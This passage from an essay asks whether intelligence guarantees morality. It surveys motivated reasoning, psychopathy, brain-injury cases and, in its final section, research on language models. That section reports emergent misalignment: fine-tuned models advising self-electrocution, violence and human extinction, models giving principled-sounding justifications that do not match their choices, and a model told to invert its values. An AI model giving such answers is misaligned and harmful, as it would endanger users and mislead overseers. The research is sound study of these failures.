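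Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about crime. It now showed how many cities had seen crime fall or rise, among those that had banned carrying concealed handguns and those that had not. The arithmetic was the same, but political views now influenced the answers. Among people with low numeracy, those whose political views fitted the correct answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose views conflicted with it. Among highly numerate people, the gap was about 45 points. As Kahan and colleagues had predicted, polarisation increased with numeracy.

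The researchers think everyone notices the tempting wrong answer first. In their account, a numerate liberal accepts that answer if it suits her. If it doesn't, she looks harder, works out the percentages and finds the answer she prefers. A less numerate liberal also wants to look harder but can't do the calculation. People therefore use their numerical ability when they dislike the first answer, and a clever slaveholder could use his in the same way to draw the conclusion he prefers from a table of sugar exports.

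A person with good evidence about gun laws would be justified in checking a surprising table more carefully, but not in giving the wrong answer. The question was what this particular experiment showed, and a person can answer that correctly while believing that the experiment was misleading.

The finding became famous, but later studies have given little support to the part about numeracy. In 2018 Thérèse Lind and colleagues gave 1,015 Swedish adults similar tables about refugees and crime. Participants who identified mainly with their nation and those who identified mainly with the wider world each did 18 to 20 percentage points better when the right answer suited them, but this gap was smaller among more numerate participants. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021 found no clear sign that polarisation grew with numeracy. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin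 and David Rand tested a large, nationally representative American sample on five contentious issues. People again did better when the answer suited their politics, and numerate people did better whether it suited them or not.

There is good evidence that people reason towards the answers they want, but little evidence that more intelligent people do it more. The replications give some support to the view that intelligence protects against moral error, since numerate participants often accepted results they disliked. But the experiments used puzzles whose answers anyone could check in a minute, and participants did not stand to lose property or income by solving them correctly.

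### Arguments for one's own side

The evidence on myside bias is less encouraging. Keith Stanovich and Richard West told American students about a German car that was eight times more likely than an ordinary family car to kill the people in another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78 per cent said yes. They told other students that the car was a Ford Explorer and that Germany was considering a ban, and only about 51 per cent said Germany should ban it. Students with higher scores on university entrance tests were just as biased as the rest.

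This resembles the error Kant described, in which we want a rule to hold in general but make an exception for ourselves. The students easily understood the danger. If each student had seen both questions side by side, the more intelligent ones might well have noticed the inconsistency. Stanovich and West have found in other tasks that intelligence helps more when people know they should put their own opinion aside. In ordinary life, though, nobody presents the two cases together. The students also had a narrower range of ability than the general population, so a weak effect of intelligence could have been hard to detect.

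Similarly, when David Perkins asked people to write down arguments on public questions, those with higher IQs thought of more arguments for their own side but hardly any more for the other. Bledsoe also used his abilities to argue for his own side, and Perkins's finding suggests why the cleverest members of a slave society might write its best defences.

These experiments concern facts and policies, but people can also apply moral principles inconsistently. Eric Luis Uhlmann and colleagues asked Americans whether it would be right to kill one man to save a hundred musicians. The man was either Tyrone Payton, with the musicians belonging to the New York Philharmonic, or Chip Ellsworth III, with the musicians belonging to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip, though they would presumably deny that a man's name or race affects whether it is right to kill him.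 The study didn't measure intelligence, so it doesn't show whether more intelligent liberals would have been more consistent.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave trolley cases to professional philosophers in different orders to test whether expertise made their judgements more stable. The order affected the philosophers' judgements at least as much as other people's, and also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. Many of these philosophers knew the cases well and had presumably thought about the principles for years. They seem to have sometimes adjusted a principle to fit the verdict they had just given.

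### Students, professors and meat

Argument can still change what people do, as Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer showed in a study published in 2020, with 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes. Half the students read a paper by James Rachels against eating meat, had the option of watching a related video, and discussed the subject for fifty minutes. The other half did the same with charitable giving. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the second.

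The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in each group contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent for the students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent for the others. A second study by the same researchers, with 730 students, found that students bought less meat after such a class.

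A drop of 7 percentage points is impressive for one reading and one discussion, and it is better evidence than a questionnaire because the students were spending their own money and had no reason to think about researchers when they ordered lunch. But Schwitzgebel and his colleagues couldn't tell which part of the class caused the drop. Rachels's argument may have persuaded the students, the video may have upset them, or they may have noticed that their classmates disapproved. Whether the students changed for the better is a moral question that can't be settled from receipts, since a skilful lecture in favour of bullfighting might also have led a few more people to attend bullfights.

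Professors who study moral argument for a living do not seem to behave better than other professors. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred American professors, comparing ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. All of them were presumably able people, so the main difference was how much time they spent thinking about ethics. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors in other departments. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the professors in other departments, and these differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The ethicists were also not noticeably better at voting, answering students'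 emails or keeping in touch with their mothers. In an earlier study of library records, Schwitzgebel had found that specialised books on ethics were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing than comparable books on other areas of philosophy.

Another year of seminars would probably not have changed how these ethicists behaved, although a rationalist can call many of them weak-willed. Perhaps the students changed what they ate for lunch because the argument was new to them, while the professors had known it for decades and had got used to not acting on it.

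In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner put similar questions to 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found an exception to the pattern. The ethicists held stricter views about eating meat than their colleagues did, and also reported eating less of it, though on most matters they again behaved no better.

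## Psychopathy and early brain injury

The ethicists who ate meat they thought it was wrong to eat were at worst a little weak-willed. Clinicians see much more serious moral failures in people who lie, steal and hurt others from childhood without apparent remorse. Some of these people still do as well as most on an IQ test. If general intelligence were enough to make someone moral, such people would not exist. Psychologists can also test them to find out what they lack, which is no longer possible with the defenders of slavery.

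Most of the evidence comes from psychopaths, and a little comes from people who injured the front of the brain as babies.

### Four sets of traits

Clinicians usually assess psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed for use with prisoners. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their file and gives them a score between 0 and 40. Researchers commonly call someone a psychopath if the score is 30 or more. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, describe the four groups of traits, called facets, that make up the score:

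- The interpersonal facet covers manipulating people and lying habitually.
- The affective facet covers callousness, lack of empathy and shallow emotions.
- The lifestyle facet covers impulsive and irresponsible behaviour.
- The antisocial facet covers crime and poor control of one's behaviour.

The threshold of 30 is a convention. Psychopathic traits seem to vary by degree across the population, with no natural gap between psychopaths and everyone else. Song and colleagues cite estimates that 1 to 4.5 per cent of adults and 10 to 35 per cent of prisoners are psychopaths.

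The psychologists Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke object to the antisocial facet because they argue that crime is a result of psychopathy and shouldn't be part of its definition. If a rater gives a man points for his convictions, his score can't explain why he has them. The affective facet matters most for the question about moral failure, because a callous man most resembles the estate owner who sees the mother's grief and sells her son anyway.

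### The clever psychopath

The idea that psychopaths are unusually clever owes much to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. Watts, Salekin and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopathy*, report that Cleckley listed good "intelligence" among 16 characteristics of the psychopath. He put the word in quotation marks because his patients often behaved foolishly, but he wrote that they often, if not usually, did very well on tests. Independent raters later read his 15 cases and judged all but one of the patients to have above average or superior intelligence.

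Cleckley's patients weren't typical. Most were educated and of average or high social standing, and he may have chosen the most striking cases for his book. Later films and novels, especially those about the cultured murderer Hannibal Lecter, made the clever psychopath a familiar figure.

Research on larger numbers of people doesn't support this picture. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, combined 105 correlations between intelligence and psychopathy and found an average of −.07, which means the two share about half of 1 per cent of their variance. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 48 out of 100 people with above-average IQs would be more psychopathic than average. The figure would be 50 if the two were unrelated, and nobody could notice that difference in daily life.

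The facets don't all relate to intelligence in the same way:

| Facet | Average correlation with IQ |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal | .14 |
| Affective | −.16 |
| Lifestyle | −.05 (not statistically significant) |
| Antisocial | −.12 (not statistically significant) |

On these figures, manipulative people are slightly more intelligent than average and callous people slightly less. The first result is shaky because it only just reached statistical significance. Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues also note in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (2020) that each of these averages rests on between 6 and 12 results. Their own study followed 292 men from a working-class area of London who took intelligence tests at age 8 and were rated for psychopathy by interviewers at 48. Those with lower childhood scores had slightly more of the affective, lifestyle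 and antisocial traits, but the scores didn't predict the interpersonal traits.

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a later meta-analysis of 143 studies, covers psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold, calculating readiness to manipulate people). None of the three had a meaningful link with intelligence. The correlation for psychopathy was about −.075, almost the same as before, and the interpersonal traits again showed no link.

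One result in that meta-analysis doesn't fit the rest. It also pooled the raw scores of 966 people from seven studies. Most of these studies had found correlations of around −.1, but the correlation in the pooled scores was −.32, or about 10 per cent of shared variance. Each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the true link, or the groups may have differed in other ways. If one study tested violent prisoners who had left school early and another tested well-educated volunteers, combining them would produce a negative correlation even if there were none within either group. Neither explanation would make Cleckley right, since a stronger negative link would mean that psychopaths are less intelligent than other people.

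Psychopaths vary in intelligence about as much as everyone else, and some are very intelligent. If psychopaths do fail morally, this counts against the claim that moral failure always involves a failure of general intelligence.

Intelligence might still help psychopaths to behave better, but the evidence is mixed. Among 1,257 American students, Watts and colleagues found some support for the idea that intelligence protects people with strong psychopathic traits against antisocial behaviour. Other researchers have found no protective effect. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* (Bate, Boduszek and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of criminals by Johansson and Kerr, in which higher verbal intelligence was associated with starting to offend later among those who were not psychopaths, but earlier among psychopaths. Intelligence may help a teenager see good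 reasons to stay out of trouble if he cares about his family or his future, but if he cares about neither, it may just help him see more opportunities to offend.

### Understanding people without being moved by them

A meta-analysis supports about half of the common view that psychopaths have normal cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, which would mean they know what other people feel but are not moved by it. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 sets of results from 142,692 people.

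People with more psychopathic traits had less affective empathy (being moved by what others feel) than others by 0.40 standard deviations, and less cognitive empathy (knowing what others feel) by 0.22. About 66 out of 100 people in the comparison groups would have more affective empathy than the average person in the psychopathic groups, and about 59 would have more cognitive empathy. In groups defined by antisocial behaviour, the gap was larger for cognitive empathy, at 0.43, than for affective empathy, at 0.11. Many people who break the law may therefore misread others without being especially cold.

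The callous traits correlated most strongly with affective empathy (−.34 to −.46). This is partly true by definition, because callousness includes a lack of empathy. Someone who reports little concern for other people's troubles on one questionnaire will probably report the same on another.

Tests with right and wrong answers avoid this problem. Song and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want or feel. Participants interpreted stories, cartoons, films or photographs of eyes. Those with more psychopathic traits scored slightly lower on average (r = −.126, about 1.6 per cent of shared variance). The correlation was slightly stronger for the interpersonal and affective traits than for the lifestyle and antisocial ones, which is surprising if manipulators are supposed to read their victims well. Among prisoners and psychiatric patients,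 the link wasn't statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

Psychologists have also tested executive functions, the abilities people use to control their thoughts and actions, such as planning, holding back impulses and switching between tasks. *Executive functions in psychopathy (2024)*, a meta-analysis of 50 studies with 5,694 participants, reports small deficits in planning and in holding back impulses, but only in people with lifestyle and antisocial traits. People with interpersonal and affective traits did better than others on some measures.

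A typical prisoner with a high score on the checklist has traits of all four kinds, so he is callous and plans badly. But the two problems seem separable. Someone who is callous but not impulsive may plan as well as anybody, and is less likely to be in prison, where psychologists could test him.

### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Psychopaths may lack the moral knowledge that hurting people is wrong, or they may know it and not care, which would make them more like the estate owner who knows the sale is wrong but wants the mill more. In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair tried to find out which is true, using a test designed for children.

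By about age four, most children treat moral rules differently from conventional ones. They say talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but hitting another child would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Blair described acts of both kinds to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure hospitals. He asked whether each act was wrong, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the person in charge permitted it.

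The other patients distinguished acts that hurt someone from acts that only broke a rule, but the psychopaths didn't. Blair had expected them to treat hitting as wrong only because a rule forbade it. Instead, they said nearly everything was wrong, even talking in class with the teacher's permission. They were also less likely to mention the victim's pain when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair suspected they were exaggerating their respect for rules to show the staff that treatment had worked.

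This suspicion makes the result hard to interpret. A man who can't tell moral rules from conventional ones might condemn everything to be safe, but so might a man who can tell them apart and wants to be released.

In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a version of the test in which condemning every act would not work. They told the prisoners that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, and asked which ones. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, although scores on some facets of psychopathy did predict performance, as did IQ. Intelligence evidently helps people distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them, though it may not give them a reason to avoid either kind.

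The new test also has a weakness. A prisoner who knows how many acts to pick can succeed by remembering which ones make other people angry, without thinking they are wrong himself. Moral internalists could say that a prisoner with no motive to avoid these acts is only reporting what others believe, and the test can't rule this out. But it does show that Blair's result was too weak to support the claim that psychopaths can't tell the difference.

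In 2018, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined 23 studies of psychopathy and moral judgement, including studies of trolley dilemmas. People with more psychopathic traits gave slightly different answers, with correlations no higher than about .16. The three psychologists concluded that there was at best modest evidence of a serious defect in psychopaths' moral judgement. Psychopaths differ from other people far more in how they treat others than in the moral judgements they express.

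### Two people injured in infancy

Brain injuries can show more directly that intelligence and moral conduct depend on different things. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antoine Bechara, Hanna Damasio and their colleagues described two young adults with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, from before they were 16 months old.

One of the two patients, a woman of 20, had been run over by a car when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but by the age of three she didn't respond to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family and from other children, lied constantly and ran away from home. She had a baby at 18 and neglected it dangerously. The other patient, a man of 23, had been three months old when surgeons removed a tumour from the right side of his brain. He grew up to be a petty thief who was sometimes violent, and he took no responsibility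 for a child he had fathered. Neither showed much guilt. Both came from stable, educated families, and their brothers and sisters had turned out well.

Both patients had normal intelligence, but they reasoned about Kohlberg's moral dilemmas like children of about ten. They thought mainly about whether the person would be punished.

People who suffer similar damage as adults differ in this respect. The best-known example is a patient called EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful accountant and a respected family man until he was 35, when surgeons removed a tumour from behind his forehead. His IQ remained well above average, but he lost one job after another, put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt and soon divorced twice. When researchers later gave him Kohlberg's dilemmas, he reasoned about them at a high level.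 He still knew what a decent and sensible person would do, but he couldn't act on that knowledge in his own life.

Anderson and his colleagues concluded that early damage had prevented the two younger patients from learning what EVR had learned before his operation. The patients' normal IQs didn't allow them to work it out later. If Anderson's group was right, children need more than general intelligence to acquire moral understanding. They may also have to feel bad when someone scolds them or another child cries, and the two patients seem not to have done so.

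This is a lot to conclude from two people. Researchers are also more likely to hear about people with early brain injuries who go on to behave badly than about those who don't, so we can't tell how often such injuries have these effects. The injuries also differed, since the woman had damage on both sides of the brain and the man only on the right. Later work gives the conclusion some support. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues studied a small group of patients with damage to the same region and found that those injured as children were more willing to approve of selfish wrongs, such as lying on a tax return, and that this willingness was greater the earlier the injury.

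Two patients are enough to show that a person can have a normal IQ and very poor moral understanding. But they are not good examples of the intelligent, calculating villain, because both managed their own lives badly. They made no plans, couldn't keep jobs and did poorly in a gambling game that required learning to give up large immediate wins to avoid larger losses. EVR also did more harm to himself than to anyone else. These injuries left IQ normal but impaired instrumental rationality as well as moral conduct.

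### Do psychopaths refute moral rationalism?

The American philosopher Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that psychopaths are a problem for moral rationalists. He had two kinds of rationalism in mind.

Michael Smith had defended a claim about concepts: it is part of the meaning of "morally wrong" that a rational person who judges an act to be wrong has some motive not to do it. Nichols tested whether people use the words this way by telling students about a psychopath of normal intelligence who kills people for money. The man says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Most of the students said he really understood that it was wrong, so they apparently saw no contradiction in someone making a moral judgement and being completely unmoved by it.

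A survey of students can't settle this. Smith allows that a person who is irrational in practical matters may judge an act wrong and be unmoved, and the students weren't asked whether the psychopath was rational. A rationalist could accept their answer and add that something is wrong with the psychopath's reason.

The other kind of rationalism is a claim about psychology, that people's ability to make moral judgements comes from their ability to reason. Nichols's argument against it went roughly like this:

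1. Psychopaths are bad at moral judgement, since they don't distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones.
2. Their powers of reasoning, including their intelligence and their ability to see things from another person's standpoint, are about as good as other people's.
3. Their emotional response to other people's suffering is unusually weak.
4. So the best explanation of their poor moral judgement is a defect of emotion.

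He supported this with another of Blair's studies, in which autistic children distinguished moral from conventional wrongs even though many struggled to work out what other people were thinking. If those children can make moral judgements despite poor mind-reading, mind-reading doesn't seem to be what psychopaths lack.

Heidi Maibom and Jeanette Kennett replied that the second premise is false. Maibom (2005) pointed to evidence that psychopaths have trouble paying attention to more than one thing, changing course when a plan fails, and holding on to a goal. In a card game that Joseph Newman and his colleagues gave to prisoners, one card in ten lost money at first, and the share of losing cards rose by ten percentage points after every ten cards. If each card wins or loses five cents, a player should be a dollar ahead after 50 cards but have nothing left of it after 90. Psychopaths kept playing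 much longer than other prisoners. Maibom argued that if psychopaths can't apply what they know to their own interests, their failure to act morally may come from the same weakness in practical reason.

Kennett (2006) made a similar argument about time. A person who reasons well about what to do recognises that her future interests give her reasons now. Kennett thinks psychopaths hardly recognise this, and that someone who can't take his own future seriously is unlikely to take other people seriously. She also read the evidence about autism differently from Nichols. Many autistic people are conscientious although they find others hard to read, and in her view they get there by caring about reasons and consistency, much as Kant thought people should. (Critics have answered that many autistic people are also distressed by others' suffering, so their conscientiousness may have the usual emotional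 source.)

Later research raises problems for both sides. It has weakened Nichols's first premise, which depended heavily on Blair's result with ten psychopaths. But it has supported his third, because weak affective empathy is among the clearest findings about psychopaths.

Maibom and Kennett are right that many psychopaths reason badly about their own lives, as Cleckley noticed when he put "intelligence" in quotation marks. But *Executive functions in psychopathy* connects poor planning and poor self-control with the lifestyle and antisocial traits, not with callousness. If bad practical reasoning made people callous, callous people should also plan badly, but they don't on these tests. The card game also counts against Maibom to some extent, because psychopaths could work out what to do when something made them pause. When Newman's team made the players wait five seconds after each card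 and look at their results, psychopaths stopped about as soon as everyone else.

I think the evidence favours a view between the two. Impulsive psychopaths have a weakness in practical reason that probably explains much of their recklessness. It doesn't explain why some people are indifferent to the harm they do, and a defect of emotion explains that better. A Kantian can still insist that this indifference is itself a failure of reason, because reason requires us to give weight to other people. No test of planning or attention could refute that claim, and none supports it. Whether psychopaths refute moral rationalism therefore depends on the same disputed arguments about what reason requires. They do refute the simpler idea that a person of normal or high intelligence must come to care about others.

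### Why a disorder can't explain a slave society

The estate owner might be a psychopath, but that would not explain why his neighbours also think he may sell the boy. By the estimates that Song and colleagues cite, a district of 1,000 adults would have between 10 and 45 psychopaths. Even if all of them supported slavery, it would become a shared principle only if several hundred people with ordinary feelings supported it too.

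Psychopaths could still have more influence than their numbers suggest, if callous people tend to rise to positions of power. This might help explain how a cruel practice begins, but not why pastors preach in its favour or why kind parents teach it to their children.

Psychopaths are also poor models for people who sincerely hold a repugnant principle. They tend to ignore the rules they grew up with, whatever those rules are. A slave society depends on people who learn its rules well and feel guilty when they break them. Huckleberry Finn felt guilty about helping Jim escape, and he could only have felt that guilt if his moral learning had worked normally. A boy with the kind of brain injury Anderson and his colleagues described might have felt no guilt about helping Jim, but he might also have turned Jim in for the reward.

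## Skill and values in language models

Anderson and his colleagues could study how early brain damage affects moral learning only after a road accident and a tumour had caused such damage. Researchers who study language models can change the models themselves. A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of human writing to predict how a text will continue, and its developers usually train it further to give helpful and inoffensive answers. Researchers can measure how well it solves problems and, separately, what it recommends when somebody could get hurt. They can then train it on new examples and see whether either changes without the other. For this reason, writers on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which began as a claim about imaginary machines, now cite experiments on language models.

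Researchers disagree about whether language models have values, and so about whether they can fail morally. When a model writes that it would never hurt anyone, it may have something like a commitment, or its training may only have made that sentence likely. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that behavioural tests alone can't settle whether models really reason about morality. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, think the usual training makes a model comply with people's preferences without giving it any concern for their welfare. If models have no values, a model that gives vile advice hasn't failed morally. The experiments could still show whether models that are good at solving problems also give decent answers.

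*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) takes the orthogonality thesis to imply that we shouldn't expect any correlation between how intelligent a machine is and how closely it shares our values. Myers and Everett point out that the thesis is about what is possible, so it is compatible with a positive correlation.

### Larger models and runaway cars

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) found such a correlation. The study used the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people about whom a self-driving car should kill when it couldn't save everyone. Takemoto gave thousands of similar cases to 75 versions of language models and calculated how much each of nine factors, such as age, social status and the number of people, affected their choices. He then measured how far each model was from the human average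 across the nine factors.

In an invented example with only two factors, suppose that being young raises someone's chance of being saved by .5 in the human decisions and by .2 in a model's decisions. High social status raises it by .4 in the human decisions and has no effect in the model's. The gaps are .3 and .4, so the distance is the square root of .09 + .16, which is .5.

Larger models were closer to the human average. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, cut the distance by about 21 per cent. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that worked through a problem at length before answering also came closer, especially the smaller ones, which is what one would expect if reasoning improves moral judgement.

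However, Takemoto mostly tested models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so his results can't show how size affects models without such training. Myers and Everett attribute the correlation largely to deliberate safety training, and say that a capable model without it doesn't agree with people as closely. Takemoto found that newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, which is weak evidence against the idea that better training methods explain the trend. But 95 per cent of his models came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to reveal gradual improvement.

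A model can also move closer to human preferences without becoming more moral. Participants in the original experiment tended to favour high-status people over low-status people. The model in the invented example differs from human preferences mostly because it ignores status, which many people would count in its favour.

### Knowing what people will condemn

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) claim that their results challenge the orthogonality thesis. They used a language model to recall decisions by robots and computers in science fiction and to write alternatives for each situation. They then tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 51 of these situations, including the nuclear attack in *The Terminator* and Bostrom's paperclip factory. They asked the model whether each possible decision was desirable and compared its answers with those of three human raters.

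The raters all agreed on 189 decisions, and Gemini gave the same verdict on 79.4 per cent of them. The fictional machines' decisions matched the raters' verdicts only 21.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave Gemini a constitution, a list of rules to apply, its agreement rose to as much as 95.8 per cent, though partly because checking a decision against rules is easier than judging whether it is desirable. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a machine naturally acquires common sense as it approaches general intelligence, so it would be unlikely to misunderstand its orders and turn everyone into paperclips.

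That may be right about misunderstanding, but Bostrom's machine could know exactly what its makers wanted and still make paperclips. The benchmark shows that Gemini can predict which decisions people will condemn, but it doesn't show that those predictions would guide Gemini's actions.

In one of the benchmark's tests, the researchers told Gemini to swap its ideas of good and bad. Without a constitution, its agreement with the raters fell to 23.3 per cent, when guessing would have given about 50 per cent. To disagree this often, the model must still have been able to tell which decisions the raters would approve of, just as the man who wanted to starve the town used the same facts about the roads as the woman who wanted to feed it.

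The result shows that Gemini's knowledge of human moral judgements didn't determine how it would use that knowledge. It doesn't show that Gemini had bad values, because the model was only following an instruction, and someone who gives wrong answers in a quiz at the host's request hasn't become a liar.

### Principled talk

A model can also sound more principled than its choices are. Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including Kohlberg's dilemma about a stolen drug. Other language models sorted the answers into Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning and put 86 per cent in the top two, which appeal to abstract principles. By the paper's estimate, only about 20 per cent of human reasoning reaches those stages.

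Larger models scored somewhat higher, but all the models' averages fell between 5.0 and 6.0. Even the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage, which Kasat and colleagues call "moral decoupling". They suspect that models in general learn the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, because raters reward that language during training. They call this "moral ventriloquism". They also admit that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what developers train models to say, so the high scores may partly reflect the choice of test.

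Eight measures of language skill, including the length of answers and the complexity of sentences, did not reliably predict a model's stage when combined (p = .183). This is weak evidence that language skill and stage are unrelated, because 13 models are too few to separate the effects of eight measures. In another analysis in the same paper, more complex sentences and denser meaning did go with higher stages, with correlations of .55 and .61. None of these measures tests general intelligence. The small model's score is more informative, because it suggests that a model can talk about universal rights without much ability.

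### From bad code to bad advice

Heylighen thinks that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that there is zero probability that one would suggest human flesh as a raw material for a paperclip factory. The probability may be close to zero for a model with the usual training, but fairly modest further training can make a model's answers much worse.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of computer code with security flaws led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model extra training on a narrow task. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Betley's group called the effect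 "emergent misalignment".

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's group had chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that the group had fixed in advance, 6 per cent were misaligned.

Wrong answers to trivia questions can have the same effect. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect with correct answers or secure code. To measure harmfulness, they used prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and counted only the worst of ten answers to each. The average scores, from 0 (harmless) to 1, were:

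| Stage of training | Trivia | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | .07 | .07 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | .71 | .39 |
| After corrective fine-tuning | .43 | .24 |

These results partly support Heylighen. If a model stored facts and values entirely separately, training it to answer trivia incorrectly should not make it recommend violence. But the results also show how easily training can change a model's apparent values, which is a problem for the view that capable models are reliably decent.

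### Changed values, lost ability or too much training

If the extra training that produces emergent misalignment simply damages the model, the harmful answers may come from confusion. The finding would then not show that skill and values can separate. It would resemble the cases of brain injury in which patients lost both their decency and their ability to run their own lives.

Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment as a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability, and cite work by Gupta and others showing that the usual way of measuring it doesn't distinguish the two. Their benchmark tests capability alongside eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. So fine-tuning alone doesn't cause the misalignment, but training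 on bad answers could still damage a model's capabilities in a way that training on good ones doesn't.

The models' self-ratings also suggest that they aren't merely confused. Vaugrante and colleagues asked their models to rate themselves on scales such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating for misalignment rose from .04 to .53 after the harmful training and fell to .19 after the corrective training. The harmful models could apparently still identify harmful conduct and describe themselves as prone to it. But the self-ratings weren't always accurate. After corrective training, models of the two smaller sizes rated themselves much less harmful, although their answers remained fairly harmful.

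Schreiber and Goldstein attribute misalignment in models trained on insecure code to overtraining. They fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. The version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down and making them beg for their life before shooting them.

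The researchers saved copies of the models during training and found that the misalignment came late. In the runs that went wrong, the models had on average learned 93 per cent of the coding task before their other answers became measurably worse. Stopping training at that point avoided the problem. The researchers had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but slowing its rate of learning removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding skill.

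This is useful advice for developers, but the results are consistent with a model being both overtrained and misaligned, despite the title *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Overtraining explains how a model came to give vicious answers, but the answers are still vicious. If anything, the timing supports the case that skill and values are separable, because the models learned the skill first and changed their other answers later. But the skill was only writing insecure code, so this can't show that their general abilities survived.

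Among the models Schreiber and Goldstein tested, larger ones were more prone to misalignment (r = .67), and the two that became misaligned both times each had more than 200 billion parameters. Takemoto, however, found that larger models come closer to human preferences. These results can both be true if larger models learn more thoroughly from whatever training they get, good or bad. They would then be like the bright boy in Virginia, who absorbed the views of the best-educated men he knew.

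Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the popular explanation that the extra training gives a model an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the training examples. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −.73 between distance and harmfulness. The rate of misalignment fell by about half on average when they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content.

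If Li and colleagues are right, these models are less like Bostrom's agent with a single terrible goal than like people who pick up a bad habit in one part of life and carry it into similar situations. But most human wrongdoing doesn't come from a single terrible goal either, and a slave trader may be gentle with his own children. The most convincing evidence that skill and values can separate would be a model that does as well as before on general tests but gives much worse moral answers. Harmfulness scores alone can't provide that evidence, but the large misaligned models still give fluent and relevant answers, so a simple loss of ability is unlikely to explain their behavior.

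### What people expect of a clever machine

Many people would be surprised by a model that is highly intelligent but not moral. Myers and Everett ran nine experiments with 3,895 participants to test whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. In most of them, participants read about an imaginary AI or, in some versions, a man called Tom. Participants who read that the AI was highly intelligent, or had suddenly become so, expected it to be more moral.

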